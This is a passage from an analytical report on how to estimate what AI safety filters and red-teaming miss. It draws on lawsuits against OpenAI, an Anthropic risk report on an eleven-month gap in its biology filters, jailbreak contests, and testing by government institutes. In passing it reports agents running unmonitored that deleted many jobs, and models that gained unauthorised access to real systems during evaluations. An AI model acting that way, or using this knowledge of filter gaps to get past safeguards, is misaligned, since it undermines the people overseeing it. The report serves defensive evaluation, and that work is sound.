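A reviewer would need more than one version of the rules to label the conversations. The Raines allege that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its models' list of disallowed content and told the models to take extra care instead. Those rules govern the models' answers, and the filter may have used different ones. The reviewer would also have to distinguish a user's cry for help, which may call for support without breaking any rule, from an answer that the model should not have given.

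OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing of November 25, the company said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death (Insurance Journal, 2025). It said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors for self-harm that dated from several years before he used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI also listed "misuse" and "unauthorized use" among possible causes.

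The company's figure of more than 100 counts ChatGPT's suggestions to seek help, while the family's figure of 377 counts flagged messages, so both could be correct. To connect them, an investigator would need to know how many of the suggestions followed a trigger and whether anything else happened. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

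Even a complete log couldn't show whether blocking the conversations would have saved his life. A block might have led him to talk to someone, or he might have turned to another service or felt more alone. The complaint argues that OpenAI should have kept its earlier rule of refusing such conversations. Comparing outcomes for similar users under different rules would test that argument better than one person's log.

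A court combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman on December 1. Neither account names the Raine case, but it is probably among them, since the family filed it in the same San Francisco court. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability, or a service, as the company argues.

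### The account linked to Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's systems scan for misuse, including use that may further violence. They had detected her ChatGPT account, which OpenAI banned in June 2025.

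The main public record of the decision is a letter that O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister after the attack. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to inform the police. OpenAI closed her account for breaking the policies, but it didn't contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required.

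The filter flagged this account, people reviewed the case, and OpenAI banned the account. The disputed decision came after detection, so better recall would not have changed it. A reconstruction should record the ban and the decision about the police separately, with the rule that applied to each, because a single "action taken" field would make the case look like a success.

The public record gives only rough delays. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times in June 2025. If the first flag came that month, the ban followed within 30 days. The attack came about eight months after the ban. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the dates of the first violating message, the first trigger or the opening of the case, all of which are needed to calculate the time to review.

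The ban did not end her access. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who open new accounts missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public. The letter doesn't specify when she opened the account, whether she broke the rules there or whether any filter triggered, so nobody can assign the account's messages to one of the four types from the letter alone.

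O'Leary says that mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI may now refer a user to the police even if the conversation doesn't mention a target, means and time. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its violence filters. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account it banned in June.

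In that last statement, people who already knew the outcome relabelled the account. A fairer test would be to place the June file, without names, among the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence that month, and ask reviewers to apply the new rules. If they referred 100 of 500 accounts, including this one, the new rules would be broader but would not have singled out the future attacker. If they referred only five, including this one, the case for the new rules would be much stronger.

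O'Leary wrote in a late February letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so some of the new rules may have been in force before the attack. When a service broadens its rules for contacting the police, it can also apply them to accounts it has already banned. The letter doesn't indicate whether OpenAI did this.

Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. The Canadian Press reported on December 5 in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) that a judge had ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.

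The conversations will let outsiders check the text, but by themselves they won't show how the filter scored each message or what the reviewers saw. Running the released text through a current classifier will produce retrospective scores, with the same limits as the later scores discussed above. A transcript also can't establish intent with certainty, because a person can describe violence to plan it, to write fiction or to express anger. Reviewers in June 2025 had to judge without knowing what would follow.

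### Why one incident gives no miss rate

Both cases became public because people died. If a filter prevents some harm, the conversations it catches are less likely to become incidents, and investigations will find misses more often than they occur in ordinary traffic. The size of the distortion follows from a short formula:

share of incidents with a miss = *m* × *h*₁ / (*m* × *h*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *h*₂)

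Here *m* is the filter's miss rate on dangerous conversations, *h*₁ is the chance of serious harm after a miss, and *h*₂ is the chance of serious harm after a catch.

| True miss rate | Share of incidents with a miss, if a catch cuts the risk tenfold | Share if a catch always prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 100% |

In the last column, every investigation finds a miss, whether the filter misses 1% or 50% of dangerous conversations. Even if catching a conversation had no effect on the outcome, one incident with a miss would be compatible with any miss rate from 2.5% to 100%.

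Collecting more incidents narrows that range without removing the bias. Lawsuits add more selection bias, because a family has to find the conversations and a lawyer has to take the case. The Raines found the conversations by searching their son's devices. Counting messages within one account doesn't help either. The filter in the invented account triggered on 24 of 60 violating messages, but all 60 came from one person and probably resembled one another, so 40% is not an estimate of the filter's recall on other users.

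A single incident also doesn't show how many similar conversations ended without harm. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI. If one in 1,000 triggered a self-harm filter in a given week, that would be 900,000 people. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take about 1,900 full-time reviewers.

A service can estimate the missing number by comparing the known incidents with a random sample of other accounts. Suppose 400,000 accounts trigger the filter at least once in a year, and the service knows of 20 that ended in serious harm. Fifteen of those 20 had a week with more than 20 triggers, as did 10 of the 200 accounts in a random sample of the others.

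The pattern appears in 75% of the incidents but in 5% of the 400,000 accounts, or about 20,000 (sampling interval about 9,700 to 36,000). Only about one in 1,300 accounts with the pattern led to a known incident. The true share that ended in harm is probably higher, because services never learn of many deaths and injuries. The service could reasonably offer all 20,000 users a helpline, but it would need much stronger evidence about an individual before calling the police.

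## Searching past traffic after a filter was found switched off

A company that finds a filter switched off knows about the fault but not whether anyone did harm while it lasted, whereas an incident investigation starts with a known harm and works back to what the filter did. The trigger log recorded nothing while the filter was off, so the company has to search the stored conversations. If it finds no harm, how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was.

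### Eleven months without a biology filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, discloses a gap of this kind on the company's human-feedback platforms, where people hired by outside vendors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers blocked nothing on these platforms until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

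The contractors' traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off blocking and stopped the system from recording triggers or sending them to reviewers. Counting the requests and verdicts on each route could have exposed the gap within a day.

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, explains how Anthropic found or closed the gap. In the same month, an outside tip led the company to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw on a data-collection platform to get an API key. Anthropic may have found one problem while investigating the other, but only the timing suggests this. A good fix would use separate flags for blocking and logging, so that traffic exempted from blocking is still logged.

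The gap also led Anthropic to raise a published risk rating. Its previous risk report, issued in February 2026 while the filters were still off, rated the risk from its models' help with known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. According to The Next Web, the company now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised that rating to low. The August report also raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, but Anthropic attributes that change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

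### The search, step by step

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them for misuse afterward. A service that deleted conversations after 30 days could have searched only the last month of the period when the filter was off.

Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every human turn from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. The company then sorted these by who had written them and why.

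| Source of the marked transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, but they did find what the report calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Whether these count as violations depends on the policy, so a full account would give their number and the rule reviewers applied.

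Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts could have missed a real threat actor. Anthropic had asked those contractors to request harmful material, which is a reason to exclude their transcripts, but it also means a threat actor's requests would have looked like assigned work. The Next Web describes a footnote saying that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Reviewing 30 of the 378 transcripts turned up nothing, but at 95% confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. Reading the other 348 would have taken one person a week or two at ten minutes each.

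Staff could also have compared each red-teaming transcript with the contractor's assignment. A contractor who had finished a task but kept asking for practical details over several days would deserve a closer look, even if each request resembled those in the assignment. The same check would work for the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams.

### How much the search could have missed

The 62 transcripts can't show the search's recall, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is gives a figure for it.

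The effect of recall is easy to calculate. If the unmarked and marked traffic together contained *k* violating transcripts and the search caught each one independently with probability *R*, then:

chance of finding none = (1 − *R*)ᵏ

The next table gives the largest *k* for which this chance is at least 5%. It excludes traffic from the red-teaming exercises and Anthropic's own teams, and it assumes the dual-use conversations were not violations.

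| Recall of the search | Violating transcripts that could remain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even a mediocre search of the whole archive can therefore set a tight limit, provided that it has some chance of catching every kind of violation. It sets no limit on any kind it can't catch. The misses also aren't really independent. If one contractor disguised every request in the same way, the search would probably miss all of them or none.

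The search's design could have lowered its recall. It covered the human turns, and a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer. It is unclear from The Next Web's account whether Sonnet 5 judged each turn by itself or with the earlier conversation. Either way, a project spread over many conversations would be hard to recognise unless someone combined the results for each contractor.

The search also seems to have used a much higher threshold than a live filter would. The two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production queries. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 triggers, and 1,197 transcripts would have to contain more than 55 each on average to account for them. The comparison is rough because contractors' traffic differs from customers', but the search probably didn't recreate the log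 that the flag had suppressed. Replaying the transcripts through the filters that should have been running would come closer.

### Measuring the search's recall

Anthropic could already make a first estimate of Sonnet 5's recall. It knows which contractors had red-teaming assignments on biology, so it could list their transcripts independently of the search and have reviewers label them. If, for example, reviewers confirmed 500 violating transcripts on that list and Sonnet 5 had marked 378 of them, its recall on red-teaming would be about 76%.

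That figure might not apply to people with bad intentions. A red-teamer usually wants to show that a model will produce something obviously harmful, while someone who wants to make a weapon may ask only about the step they are stuck on. That request could look much more like ordinary laboratory work.

Seeding the archive would test more kinds of request. Biosecurity experts would write violating transcripts that vary in how obvious they are and how many conversations they span, and engineers would mix copies into the traffic before the search. If the search marked 180 of 200 seeded transcripts, its recall on them would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The experts should report recall separately for each kind, because the average could be 90% even if the search almost never finds one of them.

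Engineers have to seed the archive before anyone adjusts the prompt. If they rewrite the prompt until it finds all the seeded transcripts, they need a new set to measure the final version. They should also remove every copy of the seeded transcripts afterwards, to protect the archive and to keep dangerous material out of future training data.

### What a random check would show

A second approach is for people to read a random sample of the exchanges that the search left unmarked. This doesn't depend on the search model's recall, but it gives only a loose upper limit on missed violations in an archive of this size. If readers find no violations in 30,000 exchanges, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 10,000, which is 13,300 violations in 133 million exchanges.

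| Exchanges read, none violating | Upper limit on violating exchanges | Work at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 133,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 13,300 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1,330 | 5,000 hours |
| 3,990,000 | 100 | 66,500 hours |

Lowering the limit to 100 would require labeling about 4 million exchanges, which would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Reviewers would also have to make almost no mistakes. If they wrongly marked one harmless exchange in 100,000, about 40 false finds would need a second look.

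One contractor who spent 200 exchanges on a weapon would matter far more than 200 contractors who each asked one crude question, so the total number of exchanges isn't the best measure of danger. A random sample of 30,000 exchanges would have only about a 4% chance of including any of that contractor's 200.

Sampling people instead of exchanges lets reviewers estimate how many people were involved, but leaves them with too much to read. To show that at most 100 of the 50,000 contractors had misused the models, they would need to examine 1,500 complete histories and find no misuse. With an average of 2,660 exchanges per person, that is again about 4 million exchanges. A model could summarise each history first, and reading the summaries at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. The limit of 100 would then depend on how reliably the summaries mentioned anything harmful.

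Narrowing the search by subject is more promising. Suppose a very broad classifier finds that 0.5% of the exchanges, or 665,000, concern biology in any way. If reviewers read 30,000 of those at random and find no violations, the upper limit is about 67 violations among all the biology exchanges. Anthropic had built a suitable classifier by June 2026, when the launch version of Fable 5's filter blocked almost every biology query.

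This saves work but assumes that hardly any help with biological weapons occurs in exchanges that the broad classifier labels as unrelated to biology. Coded language or a question that seems to be about engineering could make this assumption false. The other 132 million exchanges would still need their own sample, with the same weak limit as before. However, the assumption is easier to test than Sonnet 5's classification of what is dangerous. Seeded transcripts would show how often the broad classifier misses biology-related exchanges.

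### Anthropic's case that misuse was unlikely

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It bases this on both the search and how people used the platforms. Most of the conversations were short, and according to ai.rud.is, the company believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

Short conversations are weaker evidence than they seem, because one person can have many of them. The average contractor had 2,660 exchanges, or about eight a day over eleven months, which is enough to carry out a long project in small pieces. Anthropic could check this by counting biology exchanges per person. The argument would be much stronger if nobody outside the red-teaming exercises discussed biology on more than a few days.

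The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the premise, arguing that someone who has most of what they need may be stuck on only one or a few obstacles, and a single conversation might be enough to get past them. If so, neither the length of the conversations nor the number of days would be reassuring, and the case would depend much more on the search's recall.

The vendors' screening of contractors offers little support because, according to the risk report, many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the people Anthropic worries about in connection with known types of weapons. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

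A better argument, which thezvi also accepts, is that very few people want to build such weapons. If one person in a million would try, a random group of 50,000 has about a 5% chance of including one. If one in 100,000 would try, the chance is 39%. Contractors aren't a random group, but an outsider had no obvious reason to seek the job to get help with a weapon, since even Anthropic didn't know the filters were off. Contractors already working there, however, could have noticed that nothing blocked their requests.

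Two other findings show why the chance isn't negligible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some people therefore do try to misuse Claude in this way, though these attempts may all have come after the gap closed in April. In the API-key incident, a few contractors broke the rules by using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers that could block their requests. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

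### What the length of the gap implies

Even if nobody misused the platforms, the gap is evidence about how well Anthropic notices such faults. Anthropic itself says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and also finds it troubling that such mistakes often last so long and affect so much traffic.

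The gap lasted eleven months, so Anthropic's checks probably had a low chance of catching it in any given month. If that chance had been 50%, the gap would have lasted that long only about once in 2,000 times. If it had been 10%, the gap would have lasted that long 31% of the time. Other faults that the same checks were supposed to catch could have gone unnoticed just as easily.

A simple calculation turns this into a number of open gaps:

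average number of open gaps = new gaps per year × average duration in years

If one such gap opens each year and lasts eleven months, an average of 0.92 are open at any time. If gaps occur independently, there is a 60% chance that at least one is open today. If better checks cut the average duration to a week, that chance falls to about 2%. Finding faults faster can do as much for safety as preventing them, and it leaves much less past traffic to search.

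One long gap can't establish the average duration, because Anthropic may have caught other gaps within hours without mentioning them. A list of every filter gap found in the past two years, with start and end dates, would help establish it. The August report does describe other faults that lasted. According to thezvi, filters meant to keep certain experimental transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. ai.rud.is describes another case, in which agents ran on a sensitive computing cluster without monitoring, and staff found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

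thezvi nevertheless came away from the report slightly more positive about Anthropic, having expected mistakes at least this bad and not expected the company to disclose them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published these failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, and that no rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether eleven months is unusually long for the industry.

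## Using coverage estimates to plan red-teaming

Estimates of what a filter misses can also help an operator decide what to test next. Red-teaming takes skilled people many hours, so testers can't pursue every gap. The operator has to rank the known gaps and set aside some effort for areas where the log provides no basis for ranking.

### Ranking the gaps

A gap deserves attention if it lets through many violating requests or if those requests could do great harm. A simple score combines the two:

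priority = requests × prevalence × miss rate × severity weight

The first three factors multiply to give the expected number of misses. The table divides the invented month's 800 misses among three areas.

| Area | Requests | Violating | Miss rate | Misses | Severity weight | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment in the consumer app | 600,000 | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Fraud through the API | 360,000 | 1,200 | 12.5% | 150 | 5 | 750 |
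| Malware in the coding tool | 40,000 | 200 | 25% | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |

Harassment accounts for three quarters of the misses, but testers should start with malware. According to TSPA's *Implementing Safety by Design*, a guide for people who work on online safety, the most frequent kinds of abuse, such as spam, are usually not the most severe.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Here each step up in severity multiplies the weight by five, which puts malware first. Malware would stay first with any multiplier above about 3.5, but harassment would come first with a multiplier of three. The operator should therefore choose the weights before anyone sees the counts.

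One starting point is Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published after Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new stays at level 0 whatever its other scores.

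A jailbreak's severity can change even if the filter and the model don't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it would be at level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

The miss rate for malware is the least certain number in the table. A random sample of 2,400 requests from the coding tool would contain about 12 violations. If the filter missed 3 of those, its estimated miss rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%. Malware's priority could then be anywhere from about 275, which would put it last, to about 2,860. It might be better to label more requests first than to risk sending testers to the wrong area.

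The score also doesn't show which method to use for a gap. The consumer app's traffic already contains plenty of harassment that the filter misses, so engineers can collect examples by sampling and retrain the filter on them. Sampling finds missed malware slowly, but testers can write many more examples than the traffic contains.

### Reserving effort for areas without triggers

An area with no known misses gets a priority of zero, even if nobody has looked for any. Anthropic's contractor platforms would have scored zero for eleven months because the filters there were off.

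Some areas have no triggers by design. Anthropic lists fraud and scams that don't involve malware as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, so an analyst shouldn't expect to find them in those classifiers' logs. The operator needs to check whether another filter covers them.

Suppose an operator has 200 hours for testing and reserves 60 for areas where the filter hasn't triggered. Last month, 40 combinations of product route and policy category produced no triggers, so testers choose 15 of them at random and spend four hours on each. If 4 of the 40 have a serious gap, the testers have an 86% chance of examining at least one of those 4. Four hours may not be enough to find the gap, but a quick test can show whether the filter is running there.

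Choosing areas at random is important because testers who pick their own tend to return to subjects they know. In the remaining 140 hours, they can work down the ranking, using the stopping estimates from fuzzing to move on when new tests rarely reveal a new kind of failure.

### The feedback loop from past triggers

Reviewed triggers are the easiest source of training data and test cases because people have already labelled them. But the only violations they include are ones the filter caught. If engineers use nothing else, the filter gets better at recognising what it already recognises, and the tests don't reveal the violations it misses.

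Suppose a service receives 3,000 familiar scams and 1,000 scams of a newer kind each month. Its filter catches 90% of the familiar scams and 10% of the newer ones. The newer kind makes up a quarter of the violations but only 100 of the 2,800 correct triggers, or less than 4%.

After engineers retrain the filter on those triggers, it catches 95% of the familiar scams but still only 10% of the newer ones. It would probably score near 100% on a test set drawn from past triggers, because the old version caught every item in that set, but its recall on the traffic is 74%.

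If scammers notice what gets through and switch half of the familiar scams to the newer kind, recall falls to 42%. Correct triggers fall from 2,950 to 1,675 a month, which could look like a drop in fraud. The newer kind would then make up more than 60% of the violations but only about 15% of the correct triggers available for the next round of training.

To break the feedback loop, the operator has to add violations that the filter didn't select, such as those found in random samples, flagged by a second detector or reported by outsiders.

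Red teams can get into the same loop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic gave both teams a list of known weaknesses so that they could concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly". This probably makes testers faster, but it may also lead them towards variations on weaknesses already found. An operator with enough testers could show the list to only some of them.

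### Held-out tests of a fix

After a red team finds a weakness, engineers usually retrain the filter on its examples. The retrained filter will nearly always catch those examples. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, the operator needs a held-out test, which uses inputs the engineers never saw.

The table shows invented results for one fix.

| Inputs | Number | Triggers before the fix | Triggers after |
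|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the engineers used | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| New examples of the same weakness | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| Examples of a related weakness | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| Harmless requests on the same subjects | 1,000 | 2 | 30 |

The fix works on just over half of the new examples, so an attacker who knows the weakness would still often get through. The change from 10 to 12 could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the fix helps with the related weakness. The fix also raised the false-alarm rate on these subjects from 0.2% to 3%. A team that tested only the original examples would have reported 98% and not found these problems.

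The operator should hold out whole groups of related examples, not individual ones. If a tester wrote 50 rewordings of each request and the engineers split them at random, nearly every held-out input would have a close copy in the training data. The operator also needs a new held-out set once engineers have read the failures in the old one and trained the filter on them.

After government testers found a class of weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards, the company redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class instead of blocking only the jailbreak the testers had submitted. The company gives no detection rates from before and after the redesign, so outsiders can't judge how far the improvement extends.

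The writer thezvi applies similar reasoning to another part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. He argues that preparing for those eight is weak evidence of being prepared for an unexpected ninth, unless the eight served as a held-out test. Similarly, if a filter passes every test its engineers prepared for, that is weak evidence that it will catch content they didn't anticipate.

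### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic's filter for conversations about nuclear weapons shows how test results can differ from live use. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, after the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year red-teaming Claude. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts.

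The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It therefore missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which were 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test set was harmful, but conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare in live traffic.

A set like this provides little information about false alarms. If it had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, so even though the test produced no false alarms, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at nearly 4%. If the true rate were 1% and one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 9% of the triggers would be correct.

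The 94.8% figure may also overstate how well the classifier performs on harder cases. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples, refined the classifier after the agency's feedback and repeated the cycle. Unless the final figures came from new prompts, they partly measure how well the developers fitted the classifier to the test.

Error rates are easy to mix up. Axios corrected a sentence in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that described the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged. The figure is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

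Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it did raise false alarms. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic's system for summarising many conversations together identified these conversations as harmless discussions of current events.

The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than a test written for the classifier, because the red-teamers didn't choose their prompts with it in mind. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these prompts the classifier missed, though the company could count them from the red-teamers' records. That count would give the classifier's recall on deliberately alarming prompts, which are probably easier to catch than a careful attempt to get help. Neither Anthropic's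 announcement nor the Axios story gives a miss rate for live traffic.

### Success rate, miss rate and attacker effort

A red team's results, the amount a filter misses, and the filter's safety from a determined attacker are three separate quantities, but people often use the first as if it showed the other two.

| Quantity | Calculation | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's success rate | Successful attempts / all attempts | 40 / 2,000 = 2% |
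| Miss rate on ordinary traffic | Misses / violating requests | 800 / 4,400 = 18% |
| Attacker effort | Hours of work per successful jailbreak | 80 hours |

The filter's miss rate for ordinary users' violations and the testers' success rate can change independently. If engineers block the testers' favourite method, the success rate may fall to 0.5% and their effort may double, while ordinary users' violations get through as often as before. Lowering the filter's threshold might cut the miss rate to 12% without slowing down testers whose inputs score far below the new threshold.

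A red team's success rate depends on what it tried. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) tested the guardrail of an email automation system on 29 labelled cases. They caution that a test supports claims only under the tested conditions and "does not establish production reliability". The set is also small. Even if all 29 cases had been violations and the guardrail had caught every one, its miss rate on similar cases could still be almost 10%. Grynets and colleagues recommend reporting each score with its sample size, denominator, configuration and model version, which would make it harder to mistake a test result for a production rate.

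A low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that a filter can withstand a patient attacker:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. If *s* is 0.1%, that chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

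HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a protected model in a public contest in early 2025, and that four teams got through all eight levels. That is more than 75,000 interactions per winning team, but this ratio can overstate the strength of the defences because one of the four teams used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. An attacker who finds such a method can reuse it with little further effort.

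To measure effort, the operator has to include testers who failed. Suppose ten testers each have up to 40 hours. Four succeed, after 10, 20, 25 and 35 hours, and the other six use all 40 hours without success. The four successful testers averaged 22.5 hours, but all ten together worked 330 hours for four successes, or about 83 hours per success. The shortest time also matters, because an operator with many attackers has to worry about the quickest one.

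If no red-teamer succeeds, the rule of three still gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find a jailbreak. *Anthropic AI Security*, a web article about the company's January 2026 filter design, reports that 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. If success is equally likely in every hour, the average time needed to find one is probably at least 1,700 / 3, or about 570 hours. This limit applies to people with the same skills and information as those testers.

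The effort an attacker needs can also drop sharply overnight if someone publishes or sells a working method. In its report on the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, Anthropic says it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. An operator should update its estimate of the effort needed when such a search finds something.

### What outside testers find

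Anthropic's August 2026 risk report compares the company's sources of new jailbreaks. In thezvi's reading, UK AISI is much better at finding jailbreaks than the other sources are. He praises the institute but doubts that it is close to the limit of what skilled testers could find.

A fair comparison would also account for the hours each team worked. If an outside team found 12 weaknesses in 400 hours and the internal team found 20 in 2,000 hours, the outside team found three per 100 hours and the internal team found one. If the internal team had already found only 3 of the outside team's 12, capture–recapture would also suggest that many more weaknesses remain unknown to both teams.

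Access probably explains part of UK AISI's success. Anthropic gave the British and American government testers versions of its models with no safeguards, partial safeguards and full safeguards, along with design documents, detailed content rules and live classifier scores. The scores let a tester see whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker without this help would probably need longer, so using the institute's results to estimate attacker effort errs on the side of caution.

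Anthropic's public *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the live classifiers. It mainly seeks universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed harmful information. Its reports help find severe weaknesses but would be a poor basis for ranking everyday gaps, because participants have little reason to report narrow gaps.

Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all the bounty participants combined. If thezvi's reading is right, the company could reach that goal and still find less than UK AISI does.

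A staff member of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested the system that monitors Anthropic's own use of its AI agents. thezvi reports that the tester found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those the company already knew about. That system isn't a content filter, but the result suggests that outside testing can also confirm a company's own ranking of its vulnerabilities.

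UK AISI's access has since become uncertain. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without the institute's testing, for the first time. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. The institute has nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). That test measured how well the models could attack a simulated network, not how well filters stop users from misusing them.

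If the institute tests fewer filters, it will probably report fewer weaknesses. Companies should publish the hours of outside testing next to the number of weaknesses found, or readers may mistake the drop for an improvement in the filters.

### How much to disclose

Outsiders can't check a company's claims about its filters without some of the underlying numbers, such as how much traffic a search covered.

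After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, US Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. The incidents happened during evaluations and don't concern content filters, but someone checking a filter's miss rate would need the same information.

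The argument for secrecy is that attackers can use a detailed list of gaps to decide where to start. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this by giving a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing a weakness can raise its severity.

In the same post, however, Anthropic defends publishing software vulnerabilities responsibly, arguing that defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. That argument applies only partly to filters, because a filter's users can't fix it by installing an update, as software users can, and some weaknesses have no quick fix. Publishing a weakness after fixing it is safer, provided that held-out tests show the fix works on more than the reported examples.

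A broad estimate, such as "the filter catches about 80% of fraud requests, based on 400 labelled violations", helps an outsider judge the filter and gives an attacker very little. A more detailed finding, such as the language in which the filter misses nearly everything, would help both. Operators can therefore publish recall for broad categories, with intervals and sample sizes, and share the finer breakdown only with people who have agreed to protect it. Anthropic already publishes a long list of the cyber activities its filters should and shouldn't block, which shows their intended policy coverage but not their recall.

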